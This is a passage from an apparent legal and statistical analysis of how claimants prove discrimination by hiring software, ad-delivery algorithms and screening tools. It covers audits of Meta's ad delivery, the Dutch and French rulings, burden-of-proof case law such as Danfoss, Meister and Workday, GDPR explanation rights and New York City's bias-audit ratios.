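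A score gap found in testing can produce a negligible or a serious disparity, depending on the cut-off. A one-point penalty for Black-sounding names will rarely matter if the employer interviews nearly everyone, but it may often change who gets an interview if the employer interviews only the top ten of 2,000 applicants.

Sending matched applications through the employer's own form tests the whole process, so a difference in outcomes may come from a recruiter rather than the software. The software becomes a much more likely cause if the model shows the same response to names when tested with the vendor's actual prompt and settings. An outsider can usually submit the applications but not test the model this way, because the vendor keeps its prompt and settings secret.

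### Following an advertisement to its audience

Researchers can also test how social media platforms deliver job advertisements. They buy an advertisement, ask the platform to show it to all adults and check whom it reached. The viewers are real men and women with all their differences, including what they have clicked on before, so this test comes closer to measuring disparate impact than swapping the names on invented applications does.

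To isolate the platform's effect on who sees an advertisement, researchers often run two advertisements at the same time, with the same budget and audience, so that differences in who is online affect both. In 2021, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann advertised delivery jobs at Domino's, whose drivers were mostly men, and at Instacart, whose drivers were mostly women. Facebook showed the Domino's advertisement to a larger share of men, while LinkedIn produced no such difference. Because the two jobs required similar qualifications, Facebook could not easily attribute the gap to differences in qualifications between men and women.

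By then the US authorities were interested in housing advertisements. The Justice Department settled with Facebook's owner, Meta, in 2022, for a civil penalty of $115,054, which Chien and colleagues note was the maximum under the Fair Housing Act. Meta also agreed to build a system that corrects the delivery of housing advertisements. The settlement measures success by what it calls variance:

variance = ½ × Σ |group's share of the eligible audience − group's share of the advertisement's views|

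The eligible audience is everyone who fits the advertiser's criteria and has recently used the platform, with each person weighted by how many advertisements they normally see. If that audience is half male and half female, and 40% of an advertisement's views go to men, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 10%. Among advertisements with at least 1,000 views, Meta must keep the variance at or below 10% for 91.7% of advertisements when measured by sex and 81% when measured by race. Meta estimates race with BISG, the surname-and-address method.

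A 10% variance limit is fairly generous. In the example, the ratio of men's share to women's is 0.67, well below four-fifths. A variance of 5% would give an impact ratio of 45 ÷ 55, or 0.82. For a small minority, the ratio could fall far below 0.67 before the variance reached 10%.

*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) points out other weaknesses. Variance is calculated from views rather than people, so a platform that shows a job advertisement once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman has a variance of zero. Meta may also choose which advertisements to leave uncorrected. In a sample of political advertisements, the largest 19% received 78.9% of all views, so correcting only the smaller ones would meet the race target but leave most views uncorrected.

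The same researchers then tested the correction from outside. They ran two copies of each advertisement for a day, spent $20 on each copy, and labelled only one as housing, which switches the correction on. They couldn't leave the label off a real housing advertisement without risking rejection, so they used advertisements for things like golf, a hair product and university courses. Meta doesn't report viewers' race, so the researchers built balanced audiences from North Carolina voter records in a way that let them infer race from where the viewers lived.

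The researchers ran 36 such pairs, 18 to measure race and 18 to measure sex. The variance for race was above 10% in all 18 pairs without the correction, but with it fell below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. These figures probably make Meta's results look slightly better than they were, because the researchers couldn't see the true eligible audience and estimated it by averaging the corrected advertisements, which were bound to be close to their own average.

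Meta says it has voluntarily extended the system to job and credit advertisements. When the researchers relabelled the hair-product advertisement as a job or credit offer, 55% to 60% of its viewers were Black. That was closer to the share without any correction (60% to 65%) than to the share under the housing label (43% to 44%). This comparison doesn't depend on the researchers' estimate of the audience, but they tested only one advertisement on three audiences.

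Advertisements corrected for fairer delivery reached 9.8% fewer people on average and cost 12% more per person reached. In four of the six tests with the hair product, both groups saw the advertisement less often. An impact ratio can improve even when this happens, as long as the favoured group's exposure falls by a larger percentage, so a remedy for disparate delivery should also set a minimum for total reach.

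### The Dutch and French decisions on Facebook

Global Witness, a London-based campaign group, used a simpler version of this design in Europe. It bought advertisements that linked to real vacancies and asked Facebook to show them to adults in a given country. It specified nothing else about the audience, according to its report *New evidence of Facebook's sexist algorithm* (2023). Advertisers must also choose an objective, and the group chose one that directs advertisements to the people Facebook predicts are most likely to click. It took the results from Facebook's own advertising tool (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *EU CSOs file 4 complaints against Meta for alleged gender discrimination*, 2023).

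Ekklesia reported the main results, and an earlier Global Witness investigation in the UK had found much the same:

| Country | Job | Share of viewers |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Receptionist | 97% women |
| Netherlands | Chef | 79% men |
| France | Psychologist | 88% women |
| France | Pilot | 75% men |
| UK (earlier test) | Mechanic | 96% men |
| UK (earlier test) | Nursery nurse | 95% women |
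| Six countries together | Mechanic | 90.9% men |
| Six countries together | Preschool teacher | 78.6% women |

These figures show the shares of men and women among viewers, so calculating an impact ratio also requires knowing how many men and women use Facebook. For the Dutch receptionist job, the split among users hardly matters. A man's chance of seeing the advertisement was about 2% of a woman's if women were 40% of the eligible users, and about 5% if they were 60%. For the chef job, a woman's chance was 40% of a man's if women were 40% of the eligible users, and 18% if they were 60%. The chef ratio depends more on the split, but it is far below four-fifths in both cases.

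The opposite results for different jobs are more persuasive than any single percentage, because a mostly male audience could explain why men saw the ad for the mechanic's job but not why women saw the one for the preschool teacher's. The tests are weaker evidence of why the ads were delivered this way. Facebook was looking for people who would click, and men may click on ads for mechanics' jobs more often.

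On 12 June 2023, Global Witness and women's rights organisations complained to equality bodies in both countries. Prakken d'Oliveira's *Global Witness and Bureau Clara Wichmann file discrimination complaint against Meta* announced the Dutch petition, which described the algorithm as a black box and alleged discrimination by sex and age.

The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled on 18 February 2025 that Meta's Irish company had indirectly discriminated on the basis of sex. The complainants' lawyers, Prakken d'Oliveira, explain that the Institute treated the display of job advertisements as a service, which brought Meta within Dutch equal-treatment law. The Institute held that the tests raised a presumption of indirect discrimination, which Meta had to rebut. It had also shifted the burden of proof in an earlier complaint about Proctorio, a system for monitoring online exams.

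Meta failed to rebut the presumption. Dotto's *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules* reports that the Institute found Meta had acknowledged that gender could be part of the algorithm and had not refuted that this could promote stereotypes. MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model* describes how an algorithm that learns from clicks can reinforce such stereotypes. The Institute therefore held that Meta had a duty to monitor for and counteract stereotyping in its system, and had not shown that it did so.

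Under this reasoning, the complainants did not have to explain how Facebook selects its audience, much as staff in *Essop* did not have to explain why an exam produced unequal results. Meta's failure to monitor also counted against it, which gives companies a reason to test their own systems before someone else does.

Meta did not comment on the decision. In 2023 it responded to the tests by saying that it doesn't let advertisers target job advertisements by gender and that it works with academics and human rights groups on algorithmic fairness. That response doesn't address the tests, because Global Witness had not targeted anyone by gender. Facebook came closer to a justification in response to the UK findings, when it said that it tries to show people the advertisements that will interest them most. That may be a legitimate aim, but a European company would also have to show that no less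 discriminatory method would achieve it. The correction Meta built for US housing suggests that such a method exists.

The French Defender of Rights, an independent public watchdog, reached a similar result on 10 October 2025. Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025) reports that the watchdog found that the system treats users differently because of their gender and that this is indirect discrimination. Treating users differently because of their gender sounds like direct discrimination, which would be much harder to justify. NDTV's *Meta Rejects French Rights Watchdog's Ruling Against Algorithm* adds that the watchdog recommended that Meta make its job advertising non-discriminatory and gave it three months to report what it would do. Meta replied that it disagreed and was "assessing our options".

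Neither decision compels Meta to change anything. The French one is a recommendation, and the Dutch one is not legally binding, although experts told Dotto that a Dutch court would have to consider it if the dispute went further. Outside testing was still enough to require an answer in both cases, because the tests measured real outcomes and the gaps were very large. If only 55% of the people who saw an advertisement were men, a complainant would need to know much more about the audience.

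### Whether testers can sue

In the United States, someone who sues in federal court must have standing, meaning a concrete injury that the court can remedy. A tester's standing can be questioned because the tester never wanted the flat or the job. In *Havens Realty Corp. v. Coleman* (1982), the Supreme Court allowed a Black tester to sue a Virginia landlord who had allegedly told her falsely that no flats were available. The Fair Housing Act gives "any person" a right to truthful information about available housing, so the alleged lie was itself an injury. Her white partner had been told the truth and therefore had no claim of this kind. The organisation behind the tests could sue because the landlord's conduct had allegedly hampered its counselling work and drained its resources.

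*Havens* depends on the wording of one statute, and the Supreme Court has since read the decision narrowly. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), it held that people have standing to sue over a breach of the law only if the breach causes them concrete harm. In 2023 it dismissed as moot the case of a disabled tester who checked hotel websites for information about access, without deciding whether she had standing. In 2024 it called *Havens* an unusual case and held that an organisation can't create its own injury by spending money to oppose a defendant. The Second Circuit's 2026 ruling against the fair housing group in *CoreLogic* shows how difficult it has become for organisations to sue.

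Job testers have had some success in court. In *Kyles v. J.K. Guardian Security Services* (2000), the federal appeals court in Chicago let two Black testers sue under Title VII who had applied for a receptionist's job they did not intend to take. Nobody can bring such a claim for an invented applicant, because a fictitious person cannot be injured. An audit that submits written applications or queries the system directly will therefore usually serve as evidence in a claim by a real person whom the system rejected.

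European lawyers call paired tests "situation testing", and they mainly ask whether a court will admit the results. French law is the clearest. The criminal courts accepted such evidence in 2002, and since 2006 the criminal code has provided that refusing a tester can be an offence even if she applied only to expose discrimination. Spain has no relevant precedent, according to the Spanish judge Lousada Arochena in *Proving Discrimination*. Lousada Arochena proposes three conditions for admitting a test: the organiser must already suspect discrimination, the testers must not provoke it, and they must be identical in every relevant respect except the protected characteristic.

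The last two conditions are easy to meet with software, since a researcher can copy a CV exactly and an ordinary application can't provoke the system into anything. The requirement of prior suspicion is poorly suited to a black box, because testing may be the only way to find grounds for suspicion. A court could reasonably accept published audits of similar products, or a run of unexplained rejections, as sufficient grounds.

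Lousada Arochena also considers situation testing suitable only for direct discrimination. This follows from the logic of the internship model, because changing an applicant's name would not reveal the model's disparate impact. This view is consistent with the Dutch and French decisions, because Global Witness varied the job advertised and counted the real people who saw each ad, rather than presenting Facebook with two matched people.

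### Terms of service, blocking and computer-access law

Most platforms forbid fake accounts and automated data collection, and many employers require applicants to declare that their details are true. Testers who break these terms can be sued for breach of contract. In the United States, researchers also feared prosecution under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. Academics who wanted to test hiring sites with fictitious job seekers sued, and in *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020) a federal judge in Washington ruled that merely violating a website's terms is not a crime under the Act.

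The Supreme Court also read the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). It held that someone who is allowed to open a file does not violate the Act by using it for a forbidden purpose, but left open whether contract terms can determine which files a person may open. The appeals court in California then held that collecting data from public LinkedIn profiles probably did not violate the Act, though LinkedIn still won its claim for breach of its user agreement. A researcher who only breaches a site's terms is now fairly safe from prosecution in the United States, but can still be sued for breach of contract. British researchers have less protection, because the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes unauthorised access an offence and has no public-interest defence for research.

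A company can also block the test. In 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers studying its political advertisements, saying they had collected data without permission. Hiring sites can demand a telephone number or identity document, and an employer that receives 600 similar CVs in a month will probably notice. If the employer recognises the invented applicants and treats them differently, the results will no longer reflect how it treats real ones.

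Global Witness and Imana et al. avoided most of these problems by using tools that Facebook sells to any advertiser. Outsiders rarely have similar access to hiring software. Its customers are employers, who have little reason to let a rejected applicant test a product they may have to defend in court.

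## Proving a case when the defendant holds the data

A rejected applicant can't run a company's hiring software on a few thousand real people, whereas anyone can buy a Facebook advertisement and see whom it reached. Without the company's records, the applicant may lose at the first step, before the company has to justify anything. In *The Distribution of the Burden of Proof in EU Antidiscrimination Law*, the Slovenian constitutional judge Kogovšek Šalamon (2026) lists missing statistics and opaque company policies among the barriers claimants face.

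A court can order the company to disclose its data, accept rougher evidence from the claimant, or make the company prove that it did not discriminate. The EU's Court of Justice has mostly accepted rougher evidence and shifted the burden of proof to the company, while US judges rely mostly on disclosure.

### Danfoss and the unexplained pay gap

The Danish manufacturer Danfoss paid everyone in the same grade the same basic wage, then added individual supplements for mobility, training and seniority. Employees could not see how the company worked these out. A union brought a case for two women and showed that men in their grades earned more on average. *Proving discrimination*, by the lawyer Jacob Sand (2021), gives the gap as 6.85% across 157 workers between 1982 and 1986. The union could not tell which supplement had caused the gap, and argued that it should not have to identify the supplement.

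The Court of Justice held in 1989 that an employer must prove its pay practice is not discriminatory if the pay system is "totally lacking in transparency" and a female worker establishes that women's average pay is lower than men's across a relatively large number of employees. The judges reasoned that a woman facing such a system can show only a difference in averages, so requiring more would leave her without effective protection.

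They did not say how large the gap or the workforce had to be. Whether chance could explain a 6.85% gap depends on how much individual pay varied. Assuming half of the 157 workers were women, the gap would be 2.9 standard errors if the standard deviation of pay was 15% of the average, but 1.7 if it was 25%.

An employer that has to justify its pay criteria must also say what they mean. Úřad vlády ČR's *Judgment of the Court of 17 October 1989*, a Czech government digest of the Danfoss case, explains how this applied to a pay supplement for "mobility". If Danfoss used the word to mean the quality of people's work, it could not justify a supplement that systematically favoured men, because the judges found it inconceivable that women's work was generally worse. If it meant willingness to work varying hours in different places, Danfoss could justify the supplement by showing that this mattered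 for the employees' specific tasks. It could justify rewarding training in the same way. Length of service needed no special justification, although the court later allowed workers to challenge its use if they could raise serious doubts.

A woman who can show that a scoring model gives women lower scores on average is in much the same position as the Danfoss employees, and should not have to identify which input causes the difference. But the union in Danfoss already knew what its members and their colleagues earned, whereas an outside applicant knows at most her own score.

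### Kelly and Meister: asking for the missing information

Patrick Kelly, a teacher, applied for a course at University College Dublin and did not get a place. According to the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), he complained that he was better qualified than the least-qualified woman who was admitted. He asked an Irish court to order the university to disclose information about the other candidates.

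In *Kelly* (2011), the Court of Justice held that the EU rules on the burden of proof did not entitle the claimant to information about the other applicants' qualifications so that he could establish the initial facts of his claim. But it added that a refusal to disclose could risk undermining the purpose of those rules, and that the national court had to check whether the refusal did so in his case.

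Galina Meister's case came the next year. She was born in Russia in 1961 and had a degree in systems engineering that Germany recognised. She applied twice to Speech Design for the same kind of software job, and it rejected her both times without interviewing her or giving a reason. She suspected that the company had discriminated against her because of her sex, age and ethnic origin, and wanted to see the file of the person it had hired.

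The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-415/10 Galina Meister v Speech Design Carrier Systems GmbH* (2012), a press release, sets out the two parts of the holding:

- A worker who plausibly claims to meet the requirements of an advertised job, and whom the employer rejected, has no right under EU law to learn whether the employer hired someone else.
- A refusal to give any access to information "may be one of the factors" that a national court considers in deciding whether there are facts from which it may presume discrimination.

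The judges mentioned other facts the German court could weigh alongside the refusal. The employer did not dispute that Meister's expertise matched the advertisement, but had not invited her to interview for either vacancy.

A court may consider an employer's refusal to disclose information and still find it insufficient. Germany's Federal Labour Court dismissed Meister's claim in 2013 because, even with the employer's silence, it did not see enough to presume discrimination. An applicant with no figures therefore takes a considerable risk if she relies on a refusal. She would do better to ask a precise question, such as how many men and women the software passed, since a company can't easily cite other applicants' privacy as a reason to withhold two totals.

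National law can give claimants more than *Meister* requires. French judges may order a party to hand over evidence before trial, and in 2012 France's highest court for civil cases confirmed that employees who suspected discrimination could obtain their colleagues' pay records this way. Business secrecy and the colleagues' privacy did not automatically prevent disclosure.

### Schuch-Ghannadan and substitute statistics

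Minoo Schuch-Ghannadan worked for the Medical University of Vienna for almost 12 years on 11 fixed-term contracts, some full-time and some part-time, until the university let the last one expire. Austrian law let universities keep certain staff on successive fixed-term contracts for up to six years if they worked full-time and eight if part-time, with longer limits for finishing a project. She argued that part-time staff had to wait longer for a permanent job, and that this disadvantaged women because they work part-time more often.

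In a case the Court of Justice decided in 2019, the claimant had statistics on part-time work in Austria as a whole but none on the university staff whom the law covered. The Court held that a claimant need not produce specific statistics or facts about the affected workers if she has no access to them or can obtain them only with difficulty. *An undefined number of consecutive fixed-term contracts* (Kager, 2020) explains that she could use the general figures for her prima facie case instead. The Austrian courts still had to decide whether the law put part-time workers at a disadvantage and whether the universities could justify it.

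The ruling relaxed the requirement for specific statistics, but Schuch-Ghannadan still had national figures. They were useful because the rule was known and depended on something that Austria's statistical office counts. National figures could also help challenge software that rejects anyone with a gap in employment, if official surveys record such gaps by sex. They can't help challenge an unexplained score, because no survey covers an unknown criterion.

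General evidence has also failed in a case about one person's treatment. A man of Pakistani origin complained to the European Court of Human Rights that Spanish police had checked his identity because of his ethnicity. He cited evidence of ethnic profiling by Spanish police and the fact that officers had stopped nobody from the majority population on the same street around that time. Equinet (2022), the network of European equality bodies, reports that the court found this insufficient for a prima facie case. His claim concerned the officers' reasons for a single stop, and evidence of a wider practice establishes those less easily than it shows the effect of a general rule.

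### Efobi and the missing witnesses

Ike Efobi, a Royal Mail postman with qualifications in computing, applied for more than 30 jobs inside the company over several years and got none of them. He claimed direct race discrimination. Royal Mail called managers who knew its recruitment process but none of the people who had turned him down, and it gave the tribunal no evidence of the successful candidates' race.

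In Efobi v Royal Mail Group (2021), the UK Supreme Court confirmed that the claimant still bore the initial burden of proof. Efobi had also argued that the tribunal should have held the missing evidence against Royal Mail. Lord Leggatt replied that tribunals should use common sense about such gaps. They might ask whether a witness was available, what the witness could have said, what other evidence there was on the point, and how important the point was to the whole case. The tribunal had made no legal error by drawing no inference against Royal Mail.

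This is close to *Meister*, since both courts allow a judge to treat a defendant's silence as evidence but do not require it. For a British claimant, the difference is more in procedure. In *West Midlands Passenger Transport Executive v Singh* (1988), the Court of Appeal ordered an employer to disclose the ethnic origins of people who had applied for and obtained posts similar to the one the claimant wanted. Someone challenging a screening tool in Britain can ask for the same kind of data once she has brought a claim.

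Before bringing a claim, claimants used to be able to send an employer a statutory questionnaire, and a tribunal could draw an inference from an evasive answer or from a failure to reply within eight weeks. Parliament abolished the procedure in 2014. A claimant can still write to the employer with questions, and a tribunal may still consider how the employer responds.

### Proctorio: a presumption that the data rebutted

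In one Dutch complaint, the defendant did produce its data. During the pandemic, the Vrije Universiteit in Amsterdam used Proctorio to watch students through their webcams during exams. Robin Pocornie, a Black student, reported that the software repeatedly failed to detect her face and that she had to sit exams with a lamp shining on her. She complained to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights in 2022.

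She had no figures on how the software had treated the university's other students, only her own experience and outside research that had found face-detection software less reliable on darker skin. In December 2022 the Institute decided that together they were enough for a presumption of indirect discrimination, and gave the university a chance to disprove it.

The university then submitted the software's logs from the exams and an analysis of them. In October 2023 the Institute concluded that the university had shown the software did not disadvantage Pocornie because of her skin colour. But it found that the university had discriminated against her by handling her complaint carelessly.

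The research made her explanation plausible, and the logs were evidence of what had happened in her own exams. Without the presumption, the university might never have produced them. But a student in her position depends heavily on which records the defendant chooses and how it analyzes them, unless she can have her own expert examine the same data. Logs also record what the software registered, so they may miss what a student did to make it work, such as moving a lamp.

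### What a US claimant needs before disclosure

American claimants can demand far more documents than most Europeans can, but usually only after surviving a motion to dismiss. In deciding that motion, the judge assumes the factual allegations are true and asks whether they make a plausible case. The plaintiffs in *Mandala*, who had only national conviction statistics, lost at this stage, but plaintiffs in two later cases about automated systems got past it.

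Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts, applied for a flat with a housing voucher that would have paid most of the rent. The landlord's screening company, SafeRent, gave her a score of 324, and the landlord required 443. In *Louis v. SafeRent*, she and others alleged that the score relied on credit history and unrelated debts but ignored the voucher. Without data on SafeRent's scores by race, they cited general statistics showing that Black and Hispanic people have lower credit scores and are overrepresented among voucher holders.

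In July 2023 a federal judge allowed the plaintiffs' disparate-impact claim against SafeRent under the Fair Housing Act to proceed. The plaintiffs had identified inputs and an omission that could plausibly produce the disparity, so they did not have to know the formula. SafeRent settled in 2024 for about $2.3 million without admitting liability. It agreed that for five years it would not score voucher holders unless an independent organisation had validated the score. No court tested whether the general statistics matched SafeRent's applicants.

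The plaintiffs in *Huskey v. State Farm* collected their own data. Jacqueline Huskey, a Black homeowner in Illinois, alleged that the insurer had delayed her hail damage claim. Her lawyers relied on a survey of about 800 Black and white State Farm policyholders in the Midwest. Black respondents were 39% more likely to report having to submit extra paperwork and 20% more likely to report having had at least three conversations with staff before State Farm approved a claim. The plaintiffs attributed these differences to software that the insurer allegedly used to screen claims for fraud.

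State Farm challenged the survey, but in September 2023 the judge dismissed two of the Fair Housing Act claims and let one proceed, about the terms on which State Farm provided its services. The survey had an advantage over the statistics in *SafeRent* because it covered the defendant's own customers. It was weaker on causation, because respondents could report a delay but could not know whether software or an employee had caused it.

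The 39% is also hard to interpret without the underlying rates. Suppose 650 of the respondents were white and 150 were Black:

| White respondents asked for more paperwork | Black respondents asked for more paperwork | Ratio | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36% | 50% | 1.39 | 3.2 |
| 10% | 13.9% | 1.39 | 1.4 |

The first difference would be very unlikely to arise by chance, while the second would not be statistically significant. A survey with a few hundred more Black respondents would settle the question in either case, and is worth the expense for anyone who hopes to use the survey at trial as well as in a complaint.

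### The Workday discovery order

During discovery, when parties to a US lawsuit must exchange evidence, the plaintiffs in *Mobley* asked for Workday's own bias tests and for the records of people who had applied for jobs with its customers. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, reports that Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused both requests on 29 May 2026.

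| What the plaintiffs wanted | Ruling | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Bias-testing data, code and results | Refused | Attorney-client privilege |
| Applicant data belonging to Workday's customers | Refused | Workday has no right to obtain the data on demand |
| Workday's own EEO-1 reports and federal contractor records | Granted | Workday uses the same AI tools on its own applicants |
| Applicants' names | Moot | The plaintiffs had said elsewhere that they did not need them |

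Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications with a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice, but it does not normally protect facts. The plaintiffs argued that the code data scientists wrote for the bias tests was closer to fact than to advice. Judge Beeler relied on an earlier case in Georgia, which held that the raw data behind a statistical analysis is not privileged, but that a lawyer's choices about which data to select and how to analyse it may reveal the lawyer's thinking. Workday had represented that its lawyers curated the data, that the purpose was legal advice rather than business, and that it had not submitted the data to a regulator.

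The plaintiffs also argued that Workday had given up the privilege. According to Houston Harbaugh's *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed*, they cited Workday's disclosure of some test data to an outside auditor, its failure to keep audit data from 2023 and 2024, and a public "AI Fact Sheet" that mentioned the tests. Judge Beeler held that Workday did not give up the privilege merely by mentioning, outside the lawsuit, that the tests existed. The law firm warns that a company would probably have to produce its tests if it argued in court that it had tested for bias and found none.

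A party to a federal lawsuit must produce documents within its "possession, custody, or control". Workday stores its customers' applicant records, but the customers own them under its contracts. Favro notes in *AI Governance* that the contracts let Workday disclose customer data when the law requires it, but also let customers go to court to stop the disclosure. Judge Beeler decided that this arrangement did not give Workday control of the data.

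The plaintiffs can instead subpoena the employers for the records. CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026) advises employers to expect this. But some companies that had already received subpoenas replied that the plaintiffs should ask Workday. Judge Beeler encouraged the parties to work together on a solution.

Workday's EEO-1 reports cover only its employees. Federal contractors have also had to keep figures on applicants and hires, which could be more useful because an analyst may be able to calculate a selection rate from them. Judge Beeler considered the records relevant to what Workday knew about possible disparities. Neither the reports nor the applicant and hiring figures are designed to measure age, which is the basis of the only collective the court has certified so far.

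Workday argued that the statistics were irrelevant as well as privileged. Judge Beeler disagreed, and described imperfect statistical evidence as having "at least some probative value" for disparate impact. The bias tests had such value even though they were "not the best evidence". That remark could help claimants who must rely on surveys or estimates of race, but it concerns whether they may demand and use such evidence, and gives little guidance on whether the evidence would be enough to win.

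On 24 June Judge Lin called the decision "well-reasoned and not clearly erroneous or contrary to law". A district judge overturns this kind of ruling only for clear error, so another court could still decide differently.

The privilege ruling is defensible on its own, because the plaintiffs could run their own tests if they had the raw data. But combined with the ruling on control, it leaves them without the existing bias tests or an easy way to get the data. The privilege ruling also encourages companies to route every bias test through lawyers, even though engineers can't fix problems if they never see the results. Some of the delay was the plaintiffs' own fault, since the court had noted earlier that their lawyers seemed not to have opened whole volumes of documents for months. But Workday now argues that the plaintiffs' expert has no ages to analyse, and a judge should consider who could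 have supplied them.

### Should opacity alone shift the burden?

*Danfoss* required both an opaque system and a disparity. Someone who can't measure the disparity might argue that the opacity should be enough, on three premises:

1. The claimant cannot prove a disparity without data that only the operator has.
2. The operator can produce the data far more easily than she can.
3. A right that nobody can prove is worthless, and EU law requires effective rights.

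On this reasoning, anyone who makes important decisions with a black box would have to prove that it does not discriminate. *Danfoss* offers some support, because the judges cited their earlier ruling condemning an opaque recruitment system for preventing any supervision by the national courts.

Often only the defendant has the statistical evidence, but not always. Pocornie used published research, the State Farm plaintiffs used a survey, and the claimants in *Essop* had a report that their employer had commissioned. Global Witness measured Facebook's delivery of job advertisements from outside. The defendant is most likely to be the only source when the case concerns a single employer's private scoring tool, which outsiders can neither buy nor query.

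Sometimes the operator doesn't have the data either. An employer may never have recorded its applicants' race, and European data protection law may have discouraged it from doing so. A small company that rents its software may know which applicants passed but have no access to the vendor's tests. Disparities by sex or age are easier to measure, because most operators could count outcomes for those groups even if nobody could explain the model.

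The third premise is correct, but the conclusion does not follow. A judge can also make the right effective by ordering disclosure or by accepting a substitute for the missing figures, as in *Schuch-Ghannadan*. Advocate General Kokott, who advised the Court of Justice, wrote in her *Belov* opinion (2012) that the EU rules modify the claimant's burden without removing it entirely. In *Proving discrimination*, Mealha (2026) cites the opinion on the need for a fair balance between the two sides.

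Critics object that shifting the burden of proof to a defendant only because its model is secret presumes guilt. A company may hide its model to protect a trade secret, to stop applicants from gaming it or to keep other people's details private. If fair and biased systems are equally likely to be secret, secrecy is no evidence of bias. Suppose 20 of every 100 hiring systems are biased, and 90% of both the biased and the fair systems are secret. Then 18 of the 90 secret systems are biased, which is still 20%.

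The usual reply is that a defendant with good figures can produce them to rebut the presumption and win, as the university in Amsterdam did over Proctorio. This answers much of the objection, but the burden of proof also determines who loses when the evidence is incomplete. A company that lawfully never recorded race could lose because it could not show that its system was fair.

A company's refusal of a specific request is much better evidence of bias than ordinary secrecy. Suppose that companies with biased systems refuse to give totals for men and women 80% of the time, and companies with fair systems refuse 30% of the time. If 20 of the same 100 companies have biased systems, 16 of those would refuse, along with 24 of the companies with fair systems. Biased systems would then make up 40% of those that refuse, twice the original 20%. These numbers are invented, but the reasoning explains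 why the Court of Justice was right in *Meister* to treat refusal as a factor and not as proof.

The most reasonable rule would therefore require a disclosure order before the burden of proof shifts. The claimant would first need a specific reason for suspicion, such as a test of the same product or an unexplained rejection despite clear qualifications. The judge would then order the operator to disclose outcomes by group, with names removed, and shift the burden if it refused without a good reason. The EU's Pay Transparency Directive, which member states had to implement by 7 June 2026, sets a stricter rule for pay. An employer that has breached certain transparency duties must prove that it did not discriminate, unless the breach was minor and clearly unintentional. This presumption follows from breaking a legal duty, so the employer can't object that the law punishes legitimate secrecy.

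In 2022, the European Commission proposed something similar for AI more widely. Its AI Liability Directive would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems, and presume a breach of a relevant duty if the defendant refused. The Commission abandoned the proposal in 2025.

### What a right to an explanation adds

European claimants can also use the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated the customer a poor credit risk. Dun & Bradstreet resisted explaining the logic behind the assessment.

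In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the company actually applied to their personal data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so a complex formula is not enough, but it might be enough to tell the customer how different personal data would have changed the result. If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the disputed information to the regulator or the court, which then weighs the competing interests. A judge in a discrimination case could use the same procedure for group figures, which would answer much of the trade-secret objection.

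The right covers decisions that rest solely on automated processing. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the court held that producing a score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The right might still not cover decisions by a recruiter who really considers each application.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act lets someone affected by a decision based on the output of certain high-risk systems ask the organisation that made the decision for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies even if a human made the final choice. It will probably have little practical effect on hiring and credit before 2 December 2027, when the main rules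 for high-risk systems in those areas begin to apply.

Neither right provides an impact ratio. In the earlier example, an employer's application form removed 25% of women and 10% of men for having been out of work for a year. A woman who asked for an explanation would learn that her employment gap had ruled her out, but she would get the same explanation if the form had removed 10% of women, or only her.

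The explanation would still help her by identifying the practice. She could then look for national statistics on employment gaps and rely on *Schuch-Ghannadan*, or challenge the question as unnecessary for the job. An explanation of a complex model is less useful for identifying a practice because it might list the ten factors that most affected her score, and each could affect the next applicant's score differently.

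Claimants could pool the explanations they receive for their rejections, as Uber and Ola drivers in Amsterdam pooled legal efforts to obtain data about themselves. But a thousand explanations from rejected women would not show how many women passed, or how men fared. Successful applicants have little reason to ask why they passed, and the GDPR gives a claimant no general right to those applicants' data. To calculate selection rates, she would still need the company's records, a survey that includes people who passed, or a regulator with the power to demand the figures.

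## What regulators require companies to test and report

Some regulators require such figures. New York City makes employers publish impact ratios for certain hiring software, so a rejected applicant there may find figures online that she would otherwise need a court order to get. But the duty to publish is separate from the ban on discrimination, and an employer's compliance with it depends on whether it publishes the ratio, not on how good the ratio is.

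### How New York City calculates the ratios

New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, bars employers from using an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other factors, such as a recruiter's opinion. One employer may therefore need an audit while another using the same software does not.

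The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) gives the formulas. For software that makes yes-or-no decisions, the auditor calculates the usual impact ratio. In one of the department's examples, a tool selects 412 of 797 white applicants (51.7%) and 170 of 390 Black applicants (43.6%), so the ratio for Black applicants is 0.84. The auditor calculates separate ratios for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations such as Black women.

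For software that gives scores, the auditor finds the median score of the whole sample and calculates the share of each group that scored above it. In the department's second example, 54.3% of men and 44.7% of women scored above the median, so the women's ratio is 44.7 ÷ 54.3 = 0.82.

The median is convenient because the auditor doesn't need to know where employers set their cut-offs. But an employer with hundreds of applicants rarely interviews half of them. Suppose a tool scores 100 men and 100 women, and the employer interviews the top 20 people:

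| | Men | Women | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score above the median | 50 | 50 | 1.00 |
| Score in the top 20 | 16 | 4 | 0.25 |

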